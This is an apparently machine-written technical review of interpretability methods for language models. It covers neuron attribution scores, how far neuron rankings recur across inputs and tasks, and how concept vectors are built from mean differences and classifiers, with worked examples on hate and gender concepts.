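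The log-probability score came first on every measure Yu and Ananiadou used, but only narrowly in GPT-2 large, where it gave 3.4% and scoring the neuron's contribution without the rest of the stream gave 3.6%. Most of the benefit in that model seems to come from combining the activation with the output weights. The context in x adds a little, and somewhat more in Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare the score with the causal and gradient-based methods it is meant to replace, which take more compute. They list those comparisons as future work, so their experiment shows that the score is a good low-compute method, but not that it matches the more demanding ones.

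The researchers reran the whole model without the chosen neurons, so the later layers could respond to the change. This made the test stronger, because the score ignores those layers and could have failed for that reason. But they chose and tested the neurons on the same sentence, so the test doesn't show whether the result holds for other sentences.

### How much the top neurons explain

When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 100 top-scoring feed-forward neurons and the 200 top-scoring attention neurons for each sentence, the correct word lost more than 99% of its probability in both models. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered that probability by 0.14%.

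For questions about languages in Llama-7B, the top 100 feed-forward neurons account for only 8% of the total positive score (6.4 out of 77.4). Their combined score is still higher than the total of 2.5 for all feed-forward neurons, because the negative scores add up to about −74.9 and cancel most of the positive ones.

The top 100 neurons can still decide the outcome because the effects of the rest nearly cancel. If the scores added up, removing the top 100 would leave 71.0 pushing up and 74.9 pushing down, turning a small net gain into a net loss. A prediction can therefore depend heavily on a few neurons while thousands of others also affect it. This also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because a neuron whose removal changes the prediction may hold only a small share of the information about the answer.

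### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons they identify with their score "value neurons", because these neurons directly add information about the predicted word. Many have readable lists of promoted words. Neuron 3771 in layer 29 of GPT-2 large, for example, promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other countries. A high-scoring neuron can also promote words from more than one subject. In a basketball example on their project page, they identify neuron 1674 in layer 22, which promotes "basketball" and "hockey" but also "jazz" and "rock".

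Value neurons contribute only if something activates them. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that activate them "query neurons". These are usually earlier in the model and don't have to promote the answer themselves, so the log-probability score can miss them.

To find them, one can use the same additive structure in reverse. A value neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its input weights u with the residual stream. The stream is a sum of earlier contributions c_1, c_2 and so on, so the dot product splits into one term for each:

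u · (c_1 + c_2 + …) = u · c_1 + u · c_2 + …

Suppose three earlier neurons contribute 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 to a value neuron's dot product of 2.0. The first does the most to activate the value neuron, and the third inhibits it. The calculation ignores the normalisation step before the layer. It also ignores the non-linear function σ, which Yu and Ananiadou think usually leaves the order of the contributions unchanged.

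In their experiments, the route from early neurons to the answer often went through attention. Feed-forward neurons in the early and middle layers activated attention neurons, which carried information to the last position and activated feed-forward value neurons there. Some attention neurons were both value and query neurons, since they promoted the answer directly as well as activating later neurons. To rank the early feed-forward neurons, Yu and Ananiadou took a weighted sum of their dot products with the input weights of the attention value neurons. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) describes the calculation as a plain sum:

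query score of neuron q = Σ u_j · v_q

where v_q is the output weights of q and j runs over the attention value neurons.

Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons for each sentence lowered the correct word's probability by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. This is strong evidence that the prediction depends on these neurons, but weaker evidence for what they do. In GPT-2 large, the first feed-forward layer ranked highest as a source of activation for the attention neurons, for all six kinds of answer. Damaging such an early layer might spoil almost any prediction, and the experiment didn't measure the effect on unrelated ones. Few query neurons had readable word lists. For example, one in the first layer of GPT-2 large promotes "Lion", "Bull", "Liver", "riot" and "Gladiator".

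Other researchers have since reused both scores. *Back Attention* (2025) uses the log-probability score to trace how models answer questions that require several facts in a row, and *ACE* (2025) uses value and query scores to decide where to edit the facts used in such questions.

### Activation times gradient

Another cheap score includes the later layers. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability:

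score = m_k · ∂p/∂m_k

This estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. If the probability changed at a constant rate, lowering the activation from m_k to 0 would give

p(0) ≈ p(m_k) − m_k · ∂p/∂m_k

Rearranging this gives p(m_k) − p(0) ≈ m_k · ∂p/∂m_k, the score above. Running the model once and then doing one backward pass, from the answer back to the first layer, gives the gradient for every neuron. Because the backward pass goes through every layer after a neuron, the score includes the neuron's indirect effects as well as its direct ones.

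The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. In the four-word example, one can use the same formula with log-probability in place of probability:

| What the neuron adds | Actual gain | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.81 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 3.00 | 1.42 | 2.94 |

The gradient estimate is fairly good for the original neuron, but it misses more than half of the effect when the activation doubles, and it ranks the stronger neuron below the weaker one. Once the first word has a probability of 0.64, slightly more activation makes little difference, and the gradient measures only the effect of that small increase. Integrated gradients comes close to the true effect because it also measures the gradient at lower activations, where the word is still unlikely.

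The error in activation times gradient may be small for most neurons in a real model. Zhang and colleagues tested attribution patching, a similar method that multiplies the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on two prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, the errors added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total effect, and scoring a layer took about 0.3 seconds. They then measured the effects of 256 neurons per layer exactly and used some of those measurements to correct the remaining estimates. This lowered the error to between 0.7% and 1.2% and took less than three seconds. But setting a neuron to zero is often a bigger change than swapping in its activation from a similar prompt, so activation times gradient may have larger errors than these.

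Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that large errors come mainly from the layers after the neuron. Kramár and colleagues describe a case that matters even when the average error is low. Suppose a neuron raises a score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the neuron drops out of the ranking. As a remedy, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

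A newer variant, from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the backward pass by holding each non-linear step fixed at its value from the ordinary run, so that the gradient passes through a linear version of the model. With one backward pass, this method beat integrated gradients with ten passes in almost all of the paper's comparisons. On a subject-verb agreement test, about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour.

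Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use the same method only to propose candidates, which they then test by replacing their activations with averages or with values from a sentence whose subject differs in number. After further pruning, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main route for agreement in Pythia-1b. This two-stage procedure seems the most sensible way to use any score that takes little compute. It requires causal tests for only a short list of neurons, although it can't recover a neuron that the first stage missed.

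### Limits of a score for one word

The log-probability score leaves out the later layers, which partly explains why all the important value neurons it finds lie deep in the model. This may not be the whole explanation, since Dai and colleagues used a method that includes later layers and also found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers. But Yamamoto and colleagues used activation times gradient and found neurons for cultural knowledge mainly in the early and middle layers. The models and tasks differ too much to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the scores.

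Each ranking also applies to only one input. A neuron's activation and x both change from sentence to sentence, so a neuron that ranks highly in one may not rank highly in another.

The restriction to one target word is a more serious problem when looking for concept neurons. Suppose that the first two of the four words are insults and that the sentence ends in the first. A neuron that adds 3 to the first word's logit alone scores 2.52. A neuron that adds 3 to the logits of both insults is a better candidate for a concept neuron, but it scores only 1.81 because it also strengthens a competitor of the correct word. Yao and colleagues partly avoid the problem by scoring the contrast between two verb forms, but a concept like hate has no single opposite word to contrast with. Kavuri and colleagues instead add up a neuron's effects on a list of target words, and replace the single sentence with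 a vector averaged over many sentences.

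## How far single-prediction rankings carry over to other inputs

The simplest way to use single-prediction rankings to find neurons for a concept is to rank the neurons separately on many inputs and keep those that repeatedly rank near the top. For hate speech, one could rank the neurons of GPT-2 large on a thousand hateful comments and keep every neuron that is in the top 300 for at least half of them. This should exclude a neuron that only helps to produce one slur after one phrase. Researchers have tried several versions of this method, mostly on facts, school subjects and tasks rather than on concepts like hate.

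### Paraphrases of one fact

Dai and colleagues identified the knowledge neurons for a fact in BERT using inputs that differ only in wording. For each phrasing, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only neurons that passed for a large enough share of the phrasings. They started this cut-off at 70% and moved it in steps of five percentage points until facts of that kind had two to five neurons on average. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of the procedure.

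The phrasings share a fact but differ in grammar and vocabulary, so neurons for grammar or vocabulary should fail the filter. However, the phrasings also share an answer, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context would pass as easily as one that represents the fact about Ireland.

To test the neurons on other text, the researchers collected web passages that mention both items in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the answer. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on these passages, 0.019 on passages collected for the first item alone, and −0.018 on random ones. This is decent evidence that knowledge neurons also activate on new wordings of the same fact.

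A relation, such as place of birth, is closer to a concept because it covers many facts with different answers. Two facts with the same relation shared, on average, 1.23 of their roughly four neurons. Some of this overlap may come from facts that also share an answer, such as the many countries located in Asia. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across its facts. The table shows the effect on perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability of the correct answer, so higher is worse.

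| Relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage is mostly specific to the chosen relation. But a perplexity of 1,450 means BERT typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so there was little knowledge to erase. For citizenship, the relation BERT predicted best, perplexity rose by only 37%.

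### The same search applied to grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran this search on grammatical number. They used 1,000 English sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". The sentences contained 283 different determiner-noun pairs. They put each pair into all 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that recurred.

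In BERT, the search returned the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those". It returned another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". It returned neither neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. Zeroing the plural neuron also made words like "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used them. The plural neuron is a better candidate for a concept neuron than one that recurs only for a single fact, because it recurs across different answers and affects related words.

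Niu and colleagues nevertheless use it to argue that such neurons do not store knowledge. Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with a plural one. They conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The neuron might instead represent "more than one thing", a concept close to the grammatical plural but not identical to it.

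Their other objection is that the effects are small. Zeroing the number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results count strongly against the claim that a few neurons store a fact, but they matter less for the weaker claim that a neuron is tied to a concept and shifts the probabilities of related words.

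### Discounting neurons that many queries share

A neuron can also recur because it helps with almost any prediction. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, reduce the weight of such neurons in the way that search engines discount common words. They multiply a neuron's integrated-gradients score for a query by

log( N / (n + 1) )

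where N is the number of queries and n is the number for which the neuron is among the high scorers. They also drop every neuron that appears for more than 30% of the queries.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with multiple-choice questions on six school subjects and in six languages. For each question, they zeroed the selected neurons and divided the average change in the correct answer's probability on related questions by the change on unrelated ones:

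| Method | School subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| With the discount | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| With the discount, common neurons dropped | 5.6 | 36.0 |

When neurons were chosen by score alone, zeroing those for a biology question affected questions on other subjects about as much as related ones. Most of the specificity came from excluding shared neurons. The ratio can be high because the unrelated questions barely changed, so a ratio of 36.0 doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the related ones.

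The dropped neurons include some that promote "and" and "to", some that promote the option letters "B" and "C", and one that promotes "July", "June", "March" and other months. The month neuron looks rather like a concept neuron. The weighting suits a search for the neurons behind one question, but it penalises a neuron for recurring within a concept. Suppose 100 of 600 queries are in French. A neuron that appears for every French query and no others gets a weight of log(600/101), or 1.78, while a neuron that appears for only one query gets log(600/2), or 5.70. A search for concept neurons should count only the appearances outside the concept.

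Chen and colleagues also pooled the neurons from all the questions on a subject and used only their activity to answer new questions. This was as accurate as prompting the whole model for biology (96%) and geography (89%), but less accurate for chemistry (67% versus 71%). The pool carries over to new questions, but it includes neurons that came up only once. The test doesn't show that these neurons are special, since large groups of random neurons can also support accurate classifiers.

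### Adding up scores over a dataset

Instead of counting appearances, Yamamoto and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over a dataset:

total = Σ P(y|x) · s(x, y)

Here s is activation times gradient for question x and correct answer y, and P is the model's probability for that answer, so questions count more when that probability is higher. The dataset has 12,701 multiple-choice items about food, work and sport in 16 countries.

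Two controls remove neurons that score highly for the wrong reason. The researchers compute the same total with the questions deleted, leaving only the answer options and the instructions, and subtract it from the original. This removes neurons that help with the multiple-choice format. They then exclude the top 1% of neurons on a reading test in which the answer is always a country named in the passage, because those neurons may respond only to country names. A search for hate neurons could use near misses for the same purpose.

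The remaining neurons made up less than 1% of the total. Masking them lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but left general language tasks largely unaffected. Some test questions covered education, family and holidays, topics the researchers had not used to select the neurons, so the effect carries over to new subject matter. This is a harder test than rephrasing one fact. But the result applies to a large group of neurons, since 1% of the neurons in models of this size can be thousands.

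The researchers also looked for neurons specific to one country. They kept a neuron if its score for that country was at least half a standard deviation above its average across all 16. This threshold is low enough that a neuron can meet it for several countries at once, which may be one reason masking the neurons for one culture also reduced knowledge of related cultures.

A neuron can have a high total score because of only a few inputs. Over 1,000 inputs, a neuron that scores 0.5 on ten and zero on the rest has a total of 5. A neuron that scores 0.004 on every input has a total of 4, so it ranks lower even though it contributes throughout.

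Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, add a check for consistency across examples. They score neurons on five examples of a task, each with its answer options in three orders to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. Before adding up the scores, they discard any neuron that is among the most helpful for one example and among the most harmful for another. A neuron that ranks highly for only one of the five examples can still pass this check.

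### Recurrence within one type of answer

For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou took the 300 highest-scoring value neurons and the 300 highest-scoring query neurons. They then counted how many neurons were in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences with the same type of answer. The counts may include attention neurons as well as feed-forward ones.

| Type of answer | GPT-2 large, value | GPT-2 large, query | Llama-7B, value | Llama-7B, query |
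|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 48 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| Capital | 71 | 51 | 18 | 1 |
| Country | 64 | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Colour | 57 | 17 | 23 | 9 |
| Number | 121 | 104 | 84 | 39 |
| Month | 137 | 81 | 95 | 44 |
| *Average as a share of 300* | 27.6% | 15.7% | 14.1% | 5.2% |

Only 300 neurons, less than 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 large, make the top 300 for each sentence, so practically none would do so for half of the sentences by chance. The recurrence is therefore real, and for months it is substantial. The figure for months may be high partly because the same twelve answers must come up often, and the sentences may also be worded similarly. In Llama-7B, only 13 to 21 value neurons recurred for languages, capitals and countries.

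These counts have no control group. A neuron that helps with every kind of answer would be counted in all six rows, and the table doesn't show how many of the 137 neurons for months are also among the 121 for numbers.

### Recurrence and specificity across tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both recurrence and specificity. They studied two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B on six tasks:

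- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing a sentence with the right one of two names
- finding an object's colour in a passage
- answering science questions from an easy set
- answering science questions from a hard set

For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find the important units and 200 others to test them. They did this once with single feed-forward neurons as the units and once with whole attention heads and feed-forward layers.

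The scores come from two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both are forms of attribution patching, which here compares a unit's activations on the original input and on an altered input with a different answer. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs, and RelP uses the same simplified backward pass as Arora and colleagues. The top 10% of units for each example form its circuit, the set of units that supposedly produce the answer.

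The reuse measure starts from the set S of units that appear in at least half of a task's circuits. If C_i is the circuit for example i, then

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}. Then S is {a, b}, which covers 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4 of the circuits, and reuse is 42%.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani zeroed S and recorded the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop on a task from zeroing its own S, minus the average drop on that task from zeroing the other five tasks' sets. They also compared each S with a random set of the same size and repeated the experiments with average activations in place of zeros.

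| Measure | Heads and layers, EAP-IG | Heads and layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss over a random set, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with average activations | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Over 95% of the neurons in a typical circuit thus fall outside the recurring set. If a neuron has to appear in 75% of the examples instead of half, reuse falls below 2%, and at 85% it is practically zero. The few neurons that recur still matter a great deal on new examples, and more for their own task than for others.

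The high reuse of heads and layers is less impressive than it looks, because almost every prediction depends on the feed-forward layers. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these layers, and with EAP-IG they take up at least 20 of the 24 places in an average circuit for every task. This is also why the circuits are not specific. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that reuse of heads and layers was highest early in training, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance, so reuse can be high even when a model cannot do the task.

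The neuron results also need some qualification, because zeroing another task's neurons in Gemma 2 2B still reduced accuracy on the addition, colour and science tasks by 26% to 31% of its normal level. With EAP-IG, the colour task's set in this model has about 6,900 neurons and the hard science set about 170. Some of the colour task's apparent specificity may therefore come from the size of its set, but size can't explain why zeroing 170 neurons does so much damage to accuracy on the hard science questions. The gap also shrinks for larger circuits, to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP when each circuit contains the top 30% of neurons.

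The two attribution methods often select different neurons. Of the neurons that either method selects for a given task, both select only 16%. For heads and layers, the overlap is 23%, lower than the 56% overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Both methods select neurons with specific effects, but neither list can be the definitive set of neurons for addition or for science questions.

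Li and Subramani repeated the EAP-IG experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Reuse averaged 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were almost the same, at 28.3% and 29.7% of normal accuracy. The recurring sets of features were about a tenth the size of the recurring sets of neurons, so features gave a more compact description but not a much more consistent one. A larger dictionary of features did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks they checked.

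### Why the recurrence figures are not comparable

The 27.6% and 14.1% from Yu and Ananiadou can't be directly compared with the 3.9% and 4.5% from Li and Subramani, so the lower figures don't show that recurrence is lower in newer models. The first two figures are the number of recurring neurons divided by 300, while the other two are the share of an average circuit that recurring neurons cover. A recurring neuron can be absent from almost half of the lists, so the neurons behind the 27.6% figure may cover as little as 13.8% of an average list. For Llama-7B, the coverage is between 7% and 14.1%.

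Even after this conversion, the lists are too different to compare. A list of 300 contains only the strongest neurons, whereas the top 10% in Li and Subramani's models is at least 22,900 neurons. Yu and Ananiadou scored neurons by their direct effect on one word, and all their sentences for a given figure had the same type of answer. Li and Subramani scored the difference between two inputs, which can exclude the neurons that a search for concepts should find. In the addition task, the altered input is another addition problem, so a neuron that is equally active on all addition problems scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

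### Tasks and concepts

A task also groups inputs differently than a concept does. Addition problems share a procedure, but their numbers and answers vary. The science questions cover many subjects and share little except having a letter as the answer. Li and colleagues select neurons for the whole task because, they note, a task usually draws on many abilities that are very hard to separate. One concept can also matter in many tasks. A neuron for hate could be useful in continuing a comment, translating it or deciding whether to remove it.

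Low recurrence across a task is therefore expected if the model has concept neurons and each example involves different concepts. In the name-completion task, zeroing the 256 recurring features in Gemma 2 2B left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each example's own top features reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani propose that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

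### What low recurrence implies

If the results for tasks extend to hateful comments, most of the high-scoring neurons for one comment will be specific to its wording, last word or topic. A ranking from one comment would then be a poor guide to neurons for hate in general, even if ablation showed that its top neurons were essential to that prediction. Keeping only the neurons that score highly across hateful comments would remove most of the comment-specific ones. But neurons for punctuation or common words would also remain, so the ranking would still need to be compared with one from non-hateful text.

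A model may have concept neurons even when recurrence is low. Several neurons may have the same effect, with different ones ranking near the top each time, and a polysemantic neuron may contribute to the concept only in some contexts. A ranking can also miss a neuron that contributes to every example. Suppose one neuron raises the log-probability of the correct word by 0.02 in each of 1,000 hateful comments, but in each comment 300 other neurons, different every time, raise it by 0.03. The first neuron never enters the top 300, so its recurrence is zero. Yet its average score over all the comments is 0.02, while a neuron that helps in only one comment averages 0.00003.

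## Building a concept vector from examples

One can average the model's internal states over all the examples to get a single vector for the concept. Each neuron then needs only one score, rather than a score for each comment that is later averaged. The method works only if the vector represents the concept and not something else the examples have in common.

### Three recipes

The simplest recipe is a plain mean. Kavuri and colleagues ran GPT-2 large on 2,000 hateful comments and took the residual stream after the last layer at every token. With h_t for the state at token t, T_i for the number of tokens in comment i and N for the number of comments, the concept vector c is

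r_i = (1/T_i) Σ h_t

c = (1/N) Σ r_i

The first step averages within each comment, so a five-word insult counts as much as a long rant. The method uses only text that contains the concept.

The second recipe subtracts the mean state for texts without the concept (μ⁻) from the mean state for texts with it (μ⁺):

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Researchers mostly use this vector for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the residual stream during generation to push the text towards the concept.

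The third recipe trains a classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for image classifiers. For a concept such as stripes, Kim and colleagues collect striped pictures and random ones, record one layer's activations h for each, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier classifies a picture as striped if w · h + b is positive. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original software uses a support vector machine by default, but logistic regression is also common, and some later versions use the difference between means.

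Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. To avoid accepting meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train the classifier 500 times with different random pictures. Each time, they measure how often moving the activations slightly along w raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". They accept the concept only if this frequency differs reliably from one half.

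### The shared component

A plain mean also includes whatever the model's states have in common across all texts. Suppose that every text contributes (10, 0, 0) and hateful texts add (0, 1, 0). The mean for hateful texts is (10, 1, 0), the mean for neutral texts is (10, 0, 0), and their cosine is

100 / (√101 · √100) = 0.995

The mean vector for hateful texts is therefore almost the same as the mean vector for neutral texts. If texts about cooking add (0, 0, 1), their mean has a cosine similarity of 0.990 with the hateful mean, although the two concepts are unrelated. Subtracting the neutral mean from the hateful mean leaves (0, 1, 0), which is what hate adds.

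Ranking neurons by their dot product with the plain mean for hate would put the wrong one first. A neuron with output weights (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 10 with that mean, while a neuron with output weights (0, 1, 0), which writes the hate component, has a dot product of only 1.

These proportions are fairly realistic. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that mean-difference vectors in five Qwen3 models were 0.12 to 0.27 times as long as the residual stream, compared with about 0.1 in the example.

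Kavuri and colleagues feed their plain mean back into the model and score neurons by their effect on hate-related target words, so these words may supply much of the connection to hate that the vector lacks. For gender, they had 2,000 biographies from professions stereotyped as male and 2,000 from professions stereotyped as female. They could have subtracted one mean from the other, but kept the two means separate.

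### How whitening links the mean difference to a classifier

The mean difference ignores how much texts vary within each class. A classifier has to take this into account, because a large difference between the means is of little use if texts of the same class are widely scattered in that direction. Whitening rescales the space so that texts of the same class vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, whitening turns a state h into Σ^(−1/2) h and the mean difference d into Σ^(−1/2) d. Their dot product is

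(Σ^(−1/2) d) · (Σ^(−1/2) h) = (Σ^(−1) d) · h

The mean difference in the whitened space is thus the same as a classifier in the original space with weights

w = Σ^(−1) d

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other direction separates them better, and logistic regression approaches the same direction given enough data.

Suppose that hate raises one coordinate by 1 and leaves a second unchanged, and that anger raises both. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The mean difference is (1, 0), but w is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second coordinate removes much of the variation that comes from anger. Using w instead of the mean difference raises the separation score from 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. However, w gives a large weight to the second coordinate,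 which hate doesn't change. A neuron that writes (0, −1) has a cosine of 0 with the mean difference and 0.62 with w, so searching for neurons with w would turn up one unrelated to hate, even though w is the better classifier.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" when a classifier gives it a large weight but changing the direction has almost no effect on the model's output.

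Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of vectors between the two recipes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)^(−1) d

Here I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller λ corrects more for the covariance. In practice λ must be positive, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

The comparison covered truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To make it fair, the strength of each vector was adjusted so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the vector that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the vector that classified best. The mean difference itself wasn't always best for steering. For sentiment, a vector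 between the two had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the classification and steering texts matched.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the mean difference with logistic regression on true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the mean difference had more effect on the models' output.

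Other results are less clear. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, compared both recipes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also tested the direction of greatest variation among the examples (the first principal component). The table shows multiple-choice accuracy.

| Vector used for steering | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
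|---|---|---|
| *None* | 55.1% | 50.6% |
| Mean difference | 60.1% | 56.8% |
| Principal component | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Linear classifier | 56.1% | 56.7% |

The mean difference clearly beat the classifier in Qwen, but in Llama the two were equal and the principal component did best.

Different methods sometimes give almost the same vector. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between the mean difference and a logistic regression vector for compassion was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

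### What the negative examples cancel

Subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common. If the positive texts are hateful comments and the negative ones are encyclopedia articles, the difference will also contain rudeness, short sentences, spelling mistakes and the word "you". Using ordinary comments on the same topics as the negative texts would cancel most of this. Including some that quote slurs without being hateful would help to cancel the slurs. The texts in both sets should also be of similar length, because opening tokens make up more of the average in a short text.

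Writing the examples in pairs is one way to balance the two sets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtraction then cancels whatever each pair shares. The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two sets' averages, so two unpaired sets with the same mix of topics and styles would work equally well.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *From Stories to Features*. For each of 1,036 concepts, they gave language models a short description of the concept and a named opposite, such as admitting an error and hiding it. The models then wrote 1,000 pairs of stories for each concept, in five languages and ten genres. Each pair had one story for the concept and one for its opposite, both with the same setting. The two million stories cost about $500 in total.

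The researchers chose named opposites because subtracting the average of many other concepts can change what the vector represents. If most of the other emotions are unpleasant, a vector for calm will largely represent pleasant versus unpleasant feelings. A description of an "honesty" vector is therefore incomplete without its negative set, since honesty versus deception and honesty versus tact would give different directions.

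A second set of examples can sometimes offset a confound. Marks and Tegmark used statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of these statements correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text, so a truth vector built from them alone might represent plausibility instead. For negated statements ("is not in"), the correlation was −0.63, so combining the two sets weakens the link between truth and plausibility.

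Particular words are harder to cancel out, even in matched stories. "Sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. Scherbakov and colleagues could separate the two sides of a typical pair using only word counts, with a score of 0.986.

To test how much the vectors depended on such words, they replaced the 60 most distinctive ones with neutral nouns for ten pairs and recomputed the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, but one fell to 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above. So the vectors don't depend on just a handful of words, but they may still partly reflect word choice, because many other differences in vocabulary probably remained.

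### How many examples, and how varied

A vector can classify well long before its direction settles. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from separate samples of stories and compared them:

| Stories per side | Separation score on new stories | Cosine between two such vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 |

The ranges cover three models. Two vectors built from eight stories per side both separate the concept from its opposite quite well, but they point in very different directions, so they could pick out different neurons. Anyone using a vector to find neurons should check that its direction is stable, because a good classification score doesn't show this.

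Stability alone isn't enough either. If Kavuri and colleagues drew another 2,000 comments, the plain mean would probably be nearly the same, but the shared component would keep it stable even if the vector contained no information about hate.

The vector also depends on the source of the examples. When Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, vectors from the remaining stories had a cosine of about 0.95 with vectors from the omitted language. When they left out a genre, the cosine was about 0.92. Two language models had written the stories, and vectors from one model's stories had a cosine of about 0.87 with vectors from the other's. The choice of writer changed the direction more than the choice of language did, but a classification test would not have revealed this, because separation scores stayed above 0.99 in all three cases.

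### Which tokens to read

A state in the residual stream contains information about its own token and the text before it. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how strongly each token's state pointed along the concept vector in Qwen3-8B. Near the first layer, this depended mainly on whether the word itself was typical of the concept (a correlation of 0.36), but by the last layer that correlation had fallen to 0.075. The correlation with earlier words was 0.44 at layer 22. From layer 7 onwards, the signal was clearest at punctuation marks.

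Marks and Tegmark read the state at the punctuation mark that ends a statement, because changing the states around that point strongly affected whether the model called the statement true. When they used the last word instead, the states sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

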